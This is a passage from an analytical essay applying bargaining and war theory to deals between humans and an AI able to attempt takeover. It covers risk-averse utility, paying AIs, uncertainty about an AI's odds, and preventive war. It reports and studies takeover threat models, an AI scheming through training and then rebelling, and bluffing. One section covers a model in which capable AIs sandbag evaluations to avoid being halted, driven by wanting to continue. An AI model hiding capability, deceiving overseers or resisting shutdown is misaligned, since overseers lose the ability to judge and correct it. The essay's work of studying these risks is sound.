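| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 93.1% | 99.0% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |

These are the highest human shares the AI would accept if fighting had no downside for it except the risk of losing. The column for 1 − e^(−100w) also ends at zero, but this matters little in practice because the AI would not insist on even half of the resources until its chance of losing fell below about 2 in 10²².

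### Why the type of cost matters at certain victory

In the running example, the AI's cost of fighting is 5% of the resources. If the AI is certain to win, diminishing returns don't enlarge the share this cost secures for humans. A war would leave the AI with 95% of the resources, so any AI that prefers more to less will let humans keep at most 5%, whatever the shape of its utility curve. The formula also divides c by u′(1), which is small when returns diminish, but c is small for the same reason. Losing a few resources out of a great many lowers the AI's utility only slightly, so the two cancel.

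Diminishing returns can turn a modest loss from war into a large human share even when the AI is certain to win (p = 1), but only if the loss is something other than the resources in dispute. Suppose a war would destroy something the AI cares about for its own sake and could not replace after winning, and that this loss is worth 0.05 in utility. To avoid it, an AI with linear utility would let humans keep 5% of the resources. An AI with square-root utility would let them keep 9.75%, and one with the curve 1 − e^(−100w) would let them keep 97%.

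### A few hundred dollars against the universe

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to have utility that levels off at a very low level of wealth. Forethought is a research organization, and the paper's main example is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is now the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, and $500 already provides 0.993. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because an agent with such a function accepts the same bets however rich it becomes. It values a half chance of $100 at about $38, so it would take $40 for sure instead.

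Suppose the AI thinks a takeover attempt has a 50% chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promised. Forethought calculates that an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate.

The figure follows from comparing two expected utilities. Success would make the AI so rich that its utility would be almost exactly 1, so an attempt is worth p. An offer of x dollars is worth q(1 − e^(−0.01x)), where q is credibility, the probability the AI assigns to receiving the money. It cooperates when

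q(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > p, which rearranges to x > −ln(1 − p/q)/0.01.

With p at 0.5 and q at 0.51, the threshold is $393.18, so $394 is the lowest whole-dollar offer that works. An AI that valued resources linearly would need 0.50/0.51 of the universe, or 98%, to accept the same odds of payment.

The table gives the required offer at three levels of credibility.

| Win probability (p) | Certain payment (q = 1) | q = 0.995 | q = 0.95 |
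|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $69 | $70 | $75 |
| 0.90 | $230 | $235 | $294 |
| 0.99 | $461 | $529 | No offer works |
| 0.999 | $691 | No offer works | No offer works |

If the AI is sure of being paid, each tenfold fall in its chance of losing adds only about $230 to the price. Humans would keep almost everything, even against an AI with a 99.9% chance of winning.

The required payments stay low even when there are many AIs. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. If copies of an AI care about each other's income as much as their own, paying one of them is enough, but Forethought recommends paying every copy in case they don't. Paying a billion copies would cost about $37 billion a year, less than 0.04% of a world economy of $100 trillion.

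The degree of risk aversion can also vary widely. If the coefficient in the exponent is 10,000 times smaller, the required offer is 10,000 times larger, or $3.94 million. Such an AI is almost risk-neutral about small bets, and is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 50% chance of $2,001. Its wage would be about $1,000 a day, which humans could still afford if it did very valuable work.

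Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Forethought considers an AI that could steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With the risk-aversion coefficient in the main example, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to stealing. If the coefficient were ten times larger, $10 would provide most of the utility the AI could ever have, so it would steal.

These prices are so low because the utility function has an upper bound. Square-root utility has no bound, so the payment has to grow in proportion to the prize. An AI with a 99% chance of winning and no cost of fighting would want 98% of a planet, or 98% of a galaxy if that were the prize. With bounded utility, it would want $461 in both cases. Forethought gives this as a reason to aim for a bounded function, since without a bound, some prize would always be large enough to make the AI rebel, however small its chance of success.

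### When the AI doubts that humans will pay

The table has no price for an AI whose probability of winning, p, is at least as high as the offer's credibility, q. A takeover attempt is worth p to the AI and the offer is worth at most q, so promising more money cannot make the offer better than attempting a takeover.

Forethought concedes that extremely powerful AIs might be so sure a rebellion would succeed that no promise of payment could seem more likely to be kept, and that they would then rebel. Its hopes rest mainly on deals with earlier, weaker AIs. The AI researcher Alex Mallen, commenting on *Risk-Averse AIs*, calls the proposal a potentially good backup plan for AIs with less than about an 80% chance of taking over, if misalignment seems very likely and a pause is impossible.

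In the same discussion, Thornley says a salary worth $800 would give the AI a utility of 0.9997, so it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. This assumes the AI is certain to receive the salary. If it thought it had a 99% chance of being paid, it would attempt a takeover once its chance of success passed about 98.97%, and raising the salary to $800 million would raise that threshold by only 0.03 percentage points.

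Credibility limits deals with other kinds of AI too. A linear AI that expects to receive its share with probability q values a settlement at q(1 − h), so the largest human share becomes

h = 1 − (p − c_A)/q.

In the running example at p = 0.99, humans can keep 6% if the AI is sure they will honor the deal, about 1% if it thinks the chance is 95%, and nothing if it thinks the chance is 94%. Each point of doubt lowers the human share by nearly a point, because this AI demands more resources to make up for the risk. A satiable AI demands little more as its trust falls, until no offer is enough. For example, suppose an AI wants only 1% of the resources and thinks there is a 95% chance that humans will keep their word. At p = 0.99, it will fight if war lowers its utility by less than 0.04, even if humans offer it far more than 1%.

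A related objection, from a commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs*, is that a strong AI can best reduce its risks by taking over decisively, so that humans cannot interfere with what it values. Forethought replies to worries of this kind that a risk-averse AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing one, and could use its pay to soften one. This reply works only if payment is more likely than a successful takeover, so it does not help when a takeover is nearly certain to succeed. Even an AI with modest goals may see humans as the main threat to achieving them.

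Forethought considers actually paying AIs, both in training and in use, the most important way for humans to raise q, since capable AIs would probably detect a fake offer. Companies could also adopt honesty policies or give a team the job of paying AIs. A charitable trust could have a legal duty to fulfill AIs' reasonable requests, and governments could let AIs own property and make contracts. Small payments help because humans can make them often enough to build a long record, and the AI knows humans can easily afford them.

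An AI also has reasons to stay doubtful. Developers control almost everything it sees, including the evidence that they keep their promises. Developers and users will probably make fake offers, if only to test it. A promise of payment years from now depends on institutions that advanced AI may transform by then. These doubts matter little when p is 0.5, but at p = 0.999 the AI must put the combined chance of all such failures below one in a thousand.

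This strict limit on q assumes that the AI is left with nothing if humans break their promise, which might not hold for a very strong AI. The assumption fits an AI that reveals its misalignment and is then at its developers' mercy. But suppose the AI could still attack after humans failed to pay, with its chance of winning reduced from 99% to 90%. At q = 0.95, a large enough payment would make the deal worth almost 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.995, more than the 0.99 it expects from attacking now. An offer of about $525 would be enough, whereas no offer works under the table's assumption. A strong AI therefore needs less trust in humans if the deal leaves it able to attack later, but humans who failed to pay would then have only delayed the attack.

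One clear advantage of risk aversion when trust is limited is that other buyers face the same ceiling. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay $394 and at most a 50% chance that a hostile group will pay anything, it will stay with the humans even if the group offers the whole universe.

### What current models prefer

Present-day language models show some risk aversion. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the economists Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models menus of investments that differed in expected return and in how much the return varied. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. Their preferences also depended on irrelevant features of the menu. How strongly a model favored an option could change if the option was moved to another position or if a plainly worse third option was added.

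Cautious choices among investments do not show that a model's utility levels off. An AI with square-root utility would also choose cautiously, and it would still demand 98% of the resources at p = 0.99. A settlement depends on how a model compares a modest payment with an enormous prize. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. When the stakes were astronomically high, it chose the safe option, labeled "Cooperate", only about 2% of the time.

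Zhang and colleagues then trained the model to choose risk-aversely when the stakes were low and tested it again at astronomical stakes. The rate of safe choices rose to around 70% after training on worked answers, and to 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Adding a risk-aversion signal to the model's internal activations raised it to 39%. They found similar effects in other small models but concluded that the results were not consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. If an AI had an independent 70% chance of choosing safely at each of ten real opportunities for takeover, it would pass up all ten less than 3% of the time.

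A different method trains a model from a description of the character it should have. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained four models to act as if such a description were always in their instructions. The main test used menus of options with numerical probabilities, and the training material contained none of these.

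They also varied the format of the test, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or having the model act through a software tool. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on the benchmark's own questions. On the two Gemma models, the benchmark-trained versions did as well as the character-trained ones or better, and the larger character-trained Gemma model became too cautious. Training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards. That could hinder deals like those Forethought suggests for safety research, which defer payment until humans can check the AI's work.

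These experiments used models with at most 31 billion parameters, and the choices were hypothetical. The results show that training can change what small models say they would choose. It is harder to know whether a much more capable AI would choose the same way when it had a real opportunity to take over.

### Training an AI to want little

Forethought recommends several ways to train AIs to be risk-averse. Companies could write risk aversion into the documents that specify how their models should behave, or train models on texts that describe AIs as risk-averse. They could also offer a model real gambles with small prizes, reward the choices that match the intended utility function, and let the model spend its winnings.

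The most ambitious method adds payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. Developers set the payments so that each unit of reward always adds the same amount to the utility of the model's total pay. Suppose each success adds 0.1. With the $394 example's utility function, the first success pays $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31, because a richer model needs more money to gain the same utility. Training that maximizes reward then also favors behavior that maximizes this utility. The method has no effect if a task can only succeed or fail, since a model with any attitude to risk would maximize its chance of success. To avoid this problem, developers could let the model bet on its own performance.

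Forethought argues that risk aversion is easier to achieve than full alignment. An AI could care only about making paperclips and still be safe to bargain with, as long as it valued extra resources less and less. Trainers can also check a choice between gambles with a simple calculation, whereas they may struggle to tell whether a million lines of code follow their instructions.

The main danger is an AI that already has large ambitions and understands that it is in training. It could choose cautiously when the prizes were small, so that its trainers saw the behavior they wanted, and then rebel when it had a real chance of control. Forethought acknowledges this risk but hopes that AIs can learn risk aversion before they are able to scheme, because risk aversion is a simple target. In one experiment the paper cites, 32 examples were enough to get GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, to make risk-averse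 choices.

An AI might also reason its way out of such preferences, since preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks unwise. Forethought answers that they at least satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so nobody can exploit the AI through a series of trades it would accept. Repeating the bet many times would not change the AI's choice either, because an agent with constant absolute risk aversion that rejects each of several independent bets also rejects them as a package.

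These preferences are consistent, but that does not make them likely to emerge. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a co-author says he is unsure whether training could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse, and claims only that the chances are good enough to be worth pursuing. The commenter he was replying to would be surprised if anything like current techniques achieved it.

### If one goal has no limit

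If Yudkowsky is right that at least one of an AI's many preferences will probably be open-ended, training that lets limited resources satisfy most of them would still leave the AI wanting all the resources it could get.

How much this matters depends on the weight of the open-ended preference and on p, the AI's odds of takeover. Suppose a tiny share of the resources satisfies goals that make up 99% of the AI's utility, while the other 1% rises in proportion to everything it holds. Then u(1) is 1 and u′(1) is 0.01. Ignoring any losses from the fighting itself, the most the AI would leave humans is (1 − p)/0.01 of the resources, capped at all but the tiny share. It would leave them that maximum at p = 0.99, because a war would risk 99% of its utility to gain the last 1%. Humans would keep at most 10% at p = 0.999 and 1% at p = 0.9999.

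Yudkowsky is therefore right about the limit, but an AI with mostly satiable goals reaches it much later than one that values resources linearly. In general, the human share starts to fall when the AI's chance of losing drops below the weight of its open-ended goals. If that weight is one in a million, humans could keep nearly everything until the AI's chance of losing fell below that, provided it trusted them to nearly the same degree.

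What the AI would lose by fighting can still protect humans after that point. If a war would reduce the satisfaction of its other goals by 0.001, it would concede 0.001/0.01, or 10%, of the resources, even if it were certain to win. If it would lose only 5% of the resources, it would concede 5%, the same as an AI with no satiable goals.

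## Making an offer when the AI's odds are unknown

The most an AI will concede depends on its chance of winning, p, and humans will have to negotiate without knowing p. Suppose they think p is 0.6 when it is really 0.95. In the running example, they would expect the AI to accept a human share of up to 0.45, but it would accept no more than 0.10. A mistake like this can start a war even though both sides would have preferred some settlement to fighting.

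### How far apart the two estimates can be

Let p_A be the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning, and p_H the humans' estimate of that same chance. Each side works out its limit from its own estimate, so the AI accepts h ≤ 1 − p_A + c_A and humans accept h ≥ 1 − p_H − c_H. Some share satisfies both conditions only if

p_A − p_H ≤ c_A + c_H.

In the running example, the AI's estimate can therefore exceed the humans' by at most 0.20. The table shows the outcomes when the AI puts its chance at 0.95 and so accepts a human share of up to 0.10.

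| Humans' estimate of p | Lowest share humans accept | Shares both sides accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | None |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | None |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | Only 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05–0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0–0.10 |

Disagreement prevents a settlement only when the two sides are too optimistic relative to each other. If the AI puts p at 0.5 and humans put it at 0.8, each side rates its own chances lower than its opponent does, and the range of possible settlements widens to 0.05–0.55.

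In the destruction version, the largest gap that still allows a settlement is d/(1 − d), so a less destructive war leaves less room for disagreement. The limit is 0.25 if war would destroy a fifth of the resources, but about 0.05 if it would destroy a twentieth.

In the running example, once humans put p at 0.80 or higher, disagreement about p cannot eliminate the bargaining range, because the AI's estimate cannot exceed 1. If both sides agree that the AI is almost certain to win, this cause of war disappears, but humans can keep a share of at most a little over 0.05.

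The danger arises when an AI is confident of winning and humans do not believe it. Goldstein, who counts information failures among the causes of war, considers the reply that both sides might find the odds equally hard to estimate. Two sides that both put p at 0.7 could then settle, even if neither had much confidence in that number. But an AI would probably know things that humans do not, such as how it would attack and which systems it could already get into.

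### Choosing one offer for two possible AIs

Suppose humans know that the AI is one of two types. A moderate AI would win with probability 0.6 and accepts a human share of up to 0.45. A strong AI would win with probability 0.95 and accepts up to 0.10. The AI knows its own type, and humans make a final offer.

Humans should demand either 0.10 or 0.45. Both types of AI accept 0.10, so demanding less gains nothing. Any higher demand leads to war with a strong AI, so humans who take that risk should ask for 0.45, the most a weaker AI will accept. Economists call this a screening problem because the offer can separate the types by how they respond.

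If the AI turns out to be strong and fights, the war is worth 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10 to humans. Let z be the probability that the AI is strong. Demanding 0.45 is then worth

0.45(1 − z) − 0.10z = 0.45 − 0.55z,

while demanding 0.10 is always worth 0.10. The larger demand is better on average unless z is more than 0.35/0.55, or about 64%.

Humans who maximize their expected share would therefore take a large risk. If they thought the AI was 60% likely to be strong, they would demand 0.45, which is worth 0.12 on average. They would accept a 60% chance of a war that they would lose 95% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.02.

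In general, the threshold is the gap between the two types' chances of winning, divided by the sum of that gap and the combined costs of war. If the strong AI were certain to win, the threshold would rise to 67%. The better a strong AI's odds, the less humans get from the safe offer and the more willing they are to gamble. Raising the humans' own cost of fighting has the opposite effect: an increase from 0.15 to 0.50 lowers the threshold from 64% to 39%.

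The answer changes if humans have diminishing returns, so that even a tenth of the resources would give them most of what they want. Suppose they value a share of 0.10 at 0.9, and value both a share of 0.45 and having everything at 1. War with a strong AI is then still worth −0.10. Demanding 0.45 is now worth 1 − 1.1z, so humans should settle for 0.10 once z passes about 9%.

| Chance that the AI is strong (z) | Demand 0.45, linear value | Demand 0.10, linear value | Demand 0.45, diminishing returns | Demand 0.10, diminishing returns |
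|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.423 | 0.100 | 0.945 | 0.900 |
| 25% | 0.313 | 0.100 | 0.725 | 0.900 |
| 50% | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0.900 |
| 60% | 0.120 | 0.100 | 0.340 | 0.900 |
| 70% | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.230 | 0.900 |

Humans cannot avoid the choice by starting at 0.45 and lowering their demand if the AI refuses. A strong AI can get 0.90 by fighting, so it will keep talking only if it expects the talks to be worth at least that much. A moderate AI could also refuse and wait for the same terms. If delay hurts both types equally, no method that is sure to avoid war with a strong AI can get humans more than 0.10 from a moderate one. To do better, humans need evidence of the AI's strength that it cannot fake.

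A test could help humans judge which type of AI they face. Suppose each type is equally likely, and the test identifies either type correctly 80% of the time. Humans who maximize their expected share would demand 0.10 after a "strong" result and 0.45 after a "moderate" one. Using the test cuts the chance of war from 50% to 10% and raises the average value of their offer from 0.175 to 0.22. Humans with the diminishing returns described above would ignore this test, because a "moderate" result still leaves a 20% chance that the AI is strong. The test would have to be more than 91% accurate to change their offer.

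### Reasons to overstate strength and reasons to hide it

These calculations assume that the AI takes the test honestly. A moderate AI that convinces humans it is strong gets 0.90 of the resources instead of 0.55, so it has a reason to bluff. Humans should therefore give little weight to an AI's claims about itself. Goldstein thinks bluffing may have a larger effect between humans and AIs than between states, because humans are so uncertain about AI capabilities.

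A strong AI may not bother to correct humans who underestimate it. In the screening example, it gets 0.90 whether it fights or accepts the smaller demand, so humans bear the whole loss of 0.20 from an unnecessary war. If it had more bargaining power, it could gain by proving its strength, but the proof might also help humans defend themselves. For example, an AI that demonstrated a cyberattack would show them which weakness to repair.

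If humans can still halt the AI, the incentive reverses, because a reputation for strength leads them to shut it down instead of offering better terms. Mohseni models this case as a game in which an AI is either highly capable or not and, independently, either aligned with humans or not. A capable AI can show its capability or accept a lower payoff to hide it. Evaluators detect some attempts to hide capability, and humans then decide whether to halt the AI or let it continue.

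He proves that every highly capable AI hides, whether or not it is aligned, under three further conditions:

- Humans would halt an AI if they knew it was highly capable.
- Hiding costs the AI less than the value it places on continuing, multiplied by the chance that evaluators miss the concealment.
- Highly capable AIs are not too common.

The result covers every equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random.

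For example, suppose halting is worth 0 to humans, while continuing is worth 1 with a weak AI, 2 with a capable aligned AI and −8 with a capable misaligned one. If half of capable AIs are misaligned, continuing with a capable AI is worth −3 on average, so humans would halt any AI they knew to be capable. If continuing is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators catch half of all concealment, a capable AI gains by hiding its capability whenever the act of hiding lowers its payoff by less than 5.

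The third condition matters because humans can anticipate that AIs will hide their capability. In this example, humans let AIs with low scores continue only if no more than 40% of AIs are highly capable. Above that level, they would rather halt every AI than accept low scores that might be false, so hiding would no longer work reliably. If 20% are highly capable, humans get 0.8 on average when AIs show their capability and 0.5 when they hide it.

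Since aligned AIs hide too, catching an AI hiding would not show that it was misaligned. This depends heavily on the assumption that even an aligned AI wants to continue, because an AI that would accept being halted whenever humans wanted would have no reason to hide. Mohseni does not claim that current models follow this strategy, but he cites experiments in which researchers got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests.

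He recommends that humans not base the decision to halt on capability alone, since such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to conceal its abilities. Better detection would also help. If evaluators caught 90% of concealment in the example, hiding would be worthwhile only if concealment itself took less than 1 from the AI's payoff. Humans could also reward AIs that reveal themselves. If concealment takes 1 from the payoff, hiding is worth 4 on average to a misaligned AI, so a reward of more than 4 would be enough, provided the AI trusted humans to deliver it.

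Concealment also makes later negotiation harder. An AI that hid its strength while humans could halt it might want to reveal that strength once they no longer could. But humans would by then have a record of its low scores, and a moderately strong AI would have the same reason to claim it had been hiding its strength.

### What evaluations could measure in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR tracks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

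By 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for these tasks to measure reliably. The version of the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 were eight hours or longer. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

The uncertainty was already large below that ceiling. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little basis for an upper limit. Results have also become more sensitive to how researchers analyze them. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

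Even an accurate time horizon is hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In a METR assessment published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

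Outsiders have even less information about models that companies have not released. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that its benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind this acceleration were unreleased. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall estimate of the speed-up as between 1.3 and 3 times, but that estimate applies only to tasks that are easy to measure. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence about the cause that METR found most convincing. A government negotiating with an unreleased model might know much less about it than the company that built it.

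Benchmarks may also overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. A score could therefore be too low because the model reached the test's limit or held back, or too high because real work is messier than the test.

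### Why a capability score is not a chance of victory

A model's chance of completing a particular task can be far from even, even if the task's length matches the model's 50% time horizon. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A takeover is one particular task, and it might resemble those a model always completes or those it always fails.

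An AI attempting a takeover would also face people trying to stop it, and one visible error could end the attempt. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. According to that list, none of the original tasks involved cooperating or competing with other agents, and very few punished mistakes.

An AI's chance of victory depends on its abilities, but also on how many copies are running, what they can access, whether they have human or AI allies, and how quickly humans notice the attack. The same model could have almost no chance on an isolated server and a good chance if it already ran a country's power grid and communications. A capability test holds these circumstances fixed or leaves them out.

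Expert warnings come closer to estimating p, but they are based on judgment rather than measurement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects AI systems produced by a feedback loop of self-improvement to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Her forecast would put p close to 1, but only if the feedback loop happened. The magazine notes that many premises behind such forecasts are still hotly contested.

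Forecasts of takeover also combine the chance that an AI tries with the chance that it succeeds. A 10% forecast could mean that the AI is certain to try and has a 10% chance of succeeding, or that it has a 10% chance of trying and would be certain to succeed. In the running example, humans could keep up to 95% of the resources in the first case and 5% in the second.

Evaluations can still change how likely humans think it is that they face a strong AI. But people who value a small share almost as much as a large one must be more than 91% sure that the AI is moderate before they demand 0.45. Scores that a capable AI could deliberately lower seem unlikely to make them that sure. Without that confidence, they would have to demand only 0.10, and if the AI's chance of winning was really 0.6, it would have let them keep another 0.35 of the resources. Uncertainty about p can therefore leave humans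 with a small share even when the AI is far from certain to win.

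## Checking whether an agreed share lasts as the AI grows stronger

A settlement made when the AI is weak may no longer suit it once it is strong. Suppose humans negotiate when the AI's chance of winning is 0.4 and keep 0.60 of the resources, within the running example's range of 0.45 to 0.65. If the AI's chance later rises to 0.95, a war is worth 0.90 to it, more than twice the 0.40 it gets under the agreement. It can then demand new terms, and will let humans keep at most 0.10.

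Humans who expect their share to shrink as the AI gains power have a reason to fight while they are still strong, because nobody could hold the AI to a promise to keep the original terms. Political scientists call a war that starts from this commitment problem a preventive war.

### Fighting now or being weak later

Suppose the two sides divide one unit of resources in each of two periods, and the AI's chance of winning a war rises from 0.4 in the first period to 0.95 in the second. A war in the first period decides the division in both, so the winner takes two units, and each side bears its cost of fighting once (0.15 for humans and 0.05 for the AI). Neither side discounts the future. Fighting in the first period is worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.15 = 1.05 to humans and 2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.75 to the AI.

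If humans keep the peace, they can get at most the whole unit in the first period. Their share of the second depends on who captures the surplus. If the AI dictates terms, humans get nothing in the second period, so peace gives them at most 1.00 in total. They expect 1.05 from fighting, so they go to war even if the AI offers them everything in the first period. If humans can get the top of the range in the second period, they keep 0.10, and peace gives them up to 1.10. A settlement is then possible if they also keep at least 0.95 of the first unit.

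Both sides would do better than by fighting if humans kept 0.60 in both periods, which would give humans 1.20 in total and the AI 0.80. That agreement fails only because the AI would not honor it in the second period.

The weaker the AI is at the start, the more reason humans have to fight. The table keeps the AI's later chance of takeover at 0.95 and varies its present chance.

| AI's chance of winning now | Fighting now is worth to humans | If the AI dictates later terms (peace worth at most 1.00) | If humans get the top of the later range (peace worth at most 1.10) |
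|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.45 | Humans fight | Humans fight |
| 0.40 | 1.05 | Humans fight | Peace is possible |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | Peace is possible | Peace is possible |

### Powell's condition

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let W_A and W_H be what the AI and humans can secure by fighting now, and let W_A′ be what the AI could secure by fighting one period later. Without discounting, peace fails if

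W_A′ − W_A > total resources − (W_A + W_H).

The left side is the AI's gain in power over one period, and the right side is the surplus from avoiding war. In the example, what the AI can secure rises from 0.75 to 0.90, a gain of 0.15. The surplus is 2 − 1.80 = 0.20, so the condition does not rule out peace.

Powell's condition compares fighting with the most that the rising side can credibly promise, which is everything except what it could later get by force. An AI that dictates terms keeps more than it could get by force. It gets 1.00 in the second period instead of 0.90, so its gain is 0.25, and humans fight. Whether humans fight now can therefore depend on how well they will be able to bargain later.

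The two-period example also makes peace look easier than it may be, because humans can take half of all the resources before the AI becomes strong. If the dispute continues indefinitely and both sides are patient, one period's resources hardly matter. For the version of the model with a destruction rate, Powell shows that a single jump of Δ in win probability then leads to war if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, any jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a twentieth, the threshold is just over 5 points. A jump from 0.4 to 0.95 is 55 points, which exceeds both thresholds.

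Whether humans fight also depends on how quickly the AI's chance of winning rises. If the example has a third period and the AI dictates terms throughout, fighting at the start is worth 3 × 0.6 − 0.15 = 1.65 to humans. If the AI's chance jumps to 0.95 in the second period, peace gives them at most 1.00, so they fight. If its chance is only 0.55 in the second period and reaches 0.95 in the third, humans could still get 2 × 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.75 by fighting in the second period, so the AI has to leave them that much. Peace is then worth up to 1.00 + 0.75 = 1.75, and humans accept shares of 0.90, 0.75 and 0 in the three periods, which avoids war but still leaves them with no share at the end.

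### First strikes and concessions that shift power

Fearon described two other commitment problems, and Powell traces both to the same cause. One arises when attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose the AI would win 65% of the time if it attacked first but only 35% if humans did. Attacking first is worth 0.60 to the AI and 0.50 to humans, so no division of one unit can give both sides that much. A side that keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. In the running example, peace fails when the advantage of striking first is more than 20 percentage points, the sum of the two costs of fighting.

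The other problem arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. For an AI, it could be a chip factory or permission to train its own successor. Fearon found that if each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, the weaker side does not fight, even though each concession invites another demand. The stronger side makes a series of demands that each leave the weaker side indifferent between accepting and fighting, and the weaker side accepts them all.

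War becomes likely only if a single concession causes a large enough jump in power, which Powell puts at d/(1 − d). This is again 25 points when war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Humans could therefore avoid war by handing over control in small steps, but they might lose nearly everything without ever preferring to resist.

Peace can also fail because guarding it uses up resources. Powell points out that most models count the losses from war but not the resources spent on staying permanently ready for one. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about having to keep American forces ready to retaliate instantly, and appears to have considered attacking the Soviet Union before it acquired a large nuclear force. In the two-period example, the best peace is worth 1.10 to humans and fighting is worth 1.05. If monitoring the AI used up 0.06 in the first period, peace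 would be worth only 1.04, and humans would fight.

### Making a preventive war less attractive

The rising side can make an attack less tempting by reducing what the attacker would gain. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a rising state that keeps trade barriers in place while its rival is still strong enough to attack. The barriers hurt both economies but leave the rival less to win. Once the shift in power is over, the rising state removes the barriers.

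An AI could do something similar with a technology that only it could supply. Suppose that while it withheld the technology, each period had only 0.70 units of resources instead of 1, and that a war would make the loss permanent. Fighting in the first period would then be worth 0.6 × (2 × 0.70) − 0.15 = 0.69 to humans. They would prefer peace if they could keep the whole 0.70, even though the AI would take everything in the second period. The AI would then get a full unit, more than the 0.75 it could expect from fighting at the start. This prevents the war, but by making fighting worth less to humans.

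Humans could instead try to slow the AI's rise. Liu and Wen cite work by the political scientist Peter Schram, in which a declining state uses low-level conflict to delay the shift in power and so avoids a full war. Limiting an AI's computing power would be a milder way to delay the shift.

### Stopping the transition

Humans may also be able to halt AI development without fighting a war. Mohseni models this in two periods. After the first, humans can stop the transition to a more capable and independent AI and keep the existing agreement. If they let it continue, the two sides negotiate again based on their relative strength at that point. Humans halt if the later agreement would be worth less to them than the one they have.

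Suppose the present agreement gives humans 0.60 and the AI 0.40. Continuing would double the resources to 2, but the AI's chance of winning would rise to 0.95, and humans could then get at most 10%, or 0.20, so they halt. If the AI could bind itself to leave humans 35%, they would get 0.70 and the AI 1.30, so both would gain by continuing. Mohseni proves that when the AI can make such a binding promise, humans halt only if no later division would be at least as good for both sides and better for one.

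He also shows that if humans would halt at one level of later AI independence and bargaining power, they would halt at every higher level where an agreement exists. Humans therefore have the most reason to stop the AI that would gain the most from continuing.

An AI that cared enough about humans would not need to bind itself, but a moderately friendly one can make the commitment problem worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, the AI's capability rises fiftyfold between the two periods. If the AI gives the human payoff no weight, humans make wasteful halts in 65% of the later situations he tests. At a weight of 0.8, the figure rises to 86%, because a friendlier AI offers humans a better agreement in the first period, which gives them more to protect. It falls to 43% at a weight of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

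A halt protects the human share only if humans recognize when to call one and can still enforce it. An AI that expects humans to halt it may hide how capable it has become, as in Mohseni's model of concealment.

### Dealing with an AI before it is strong

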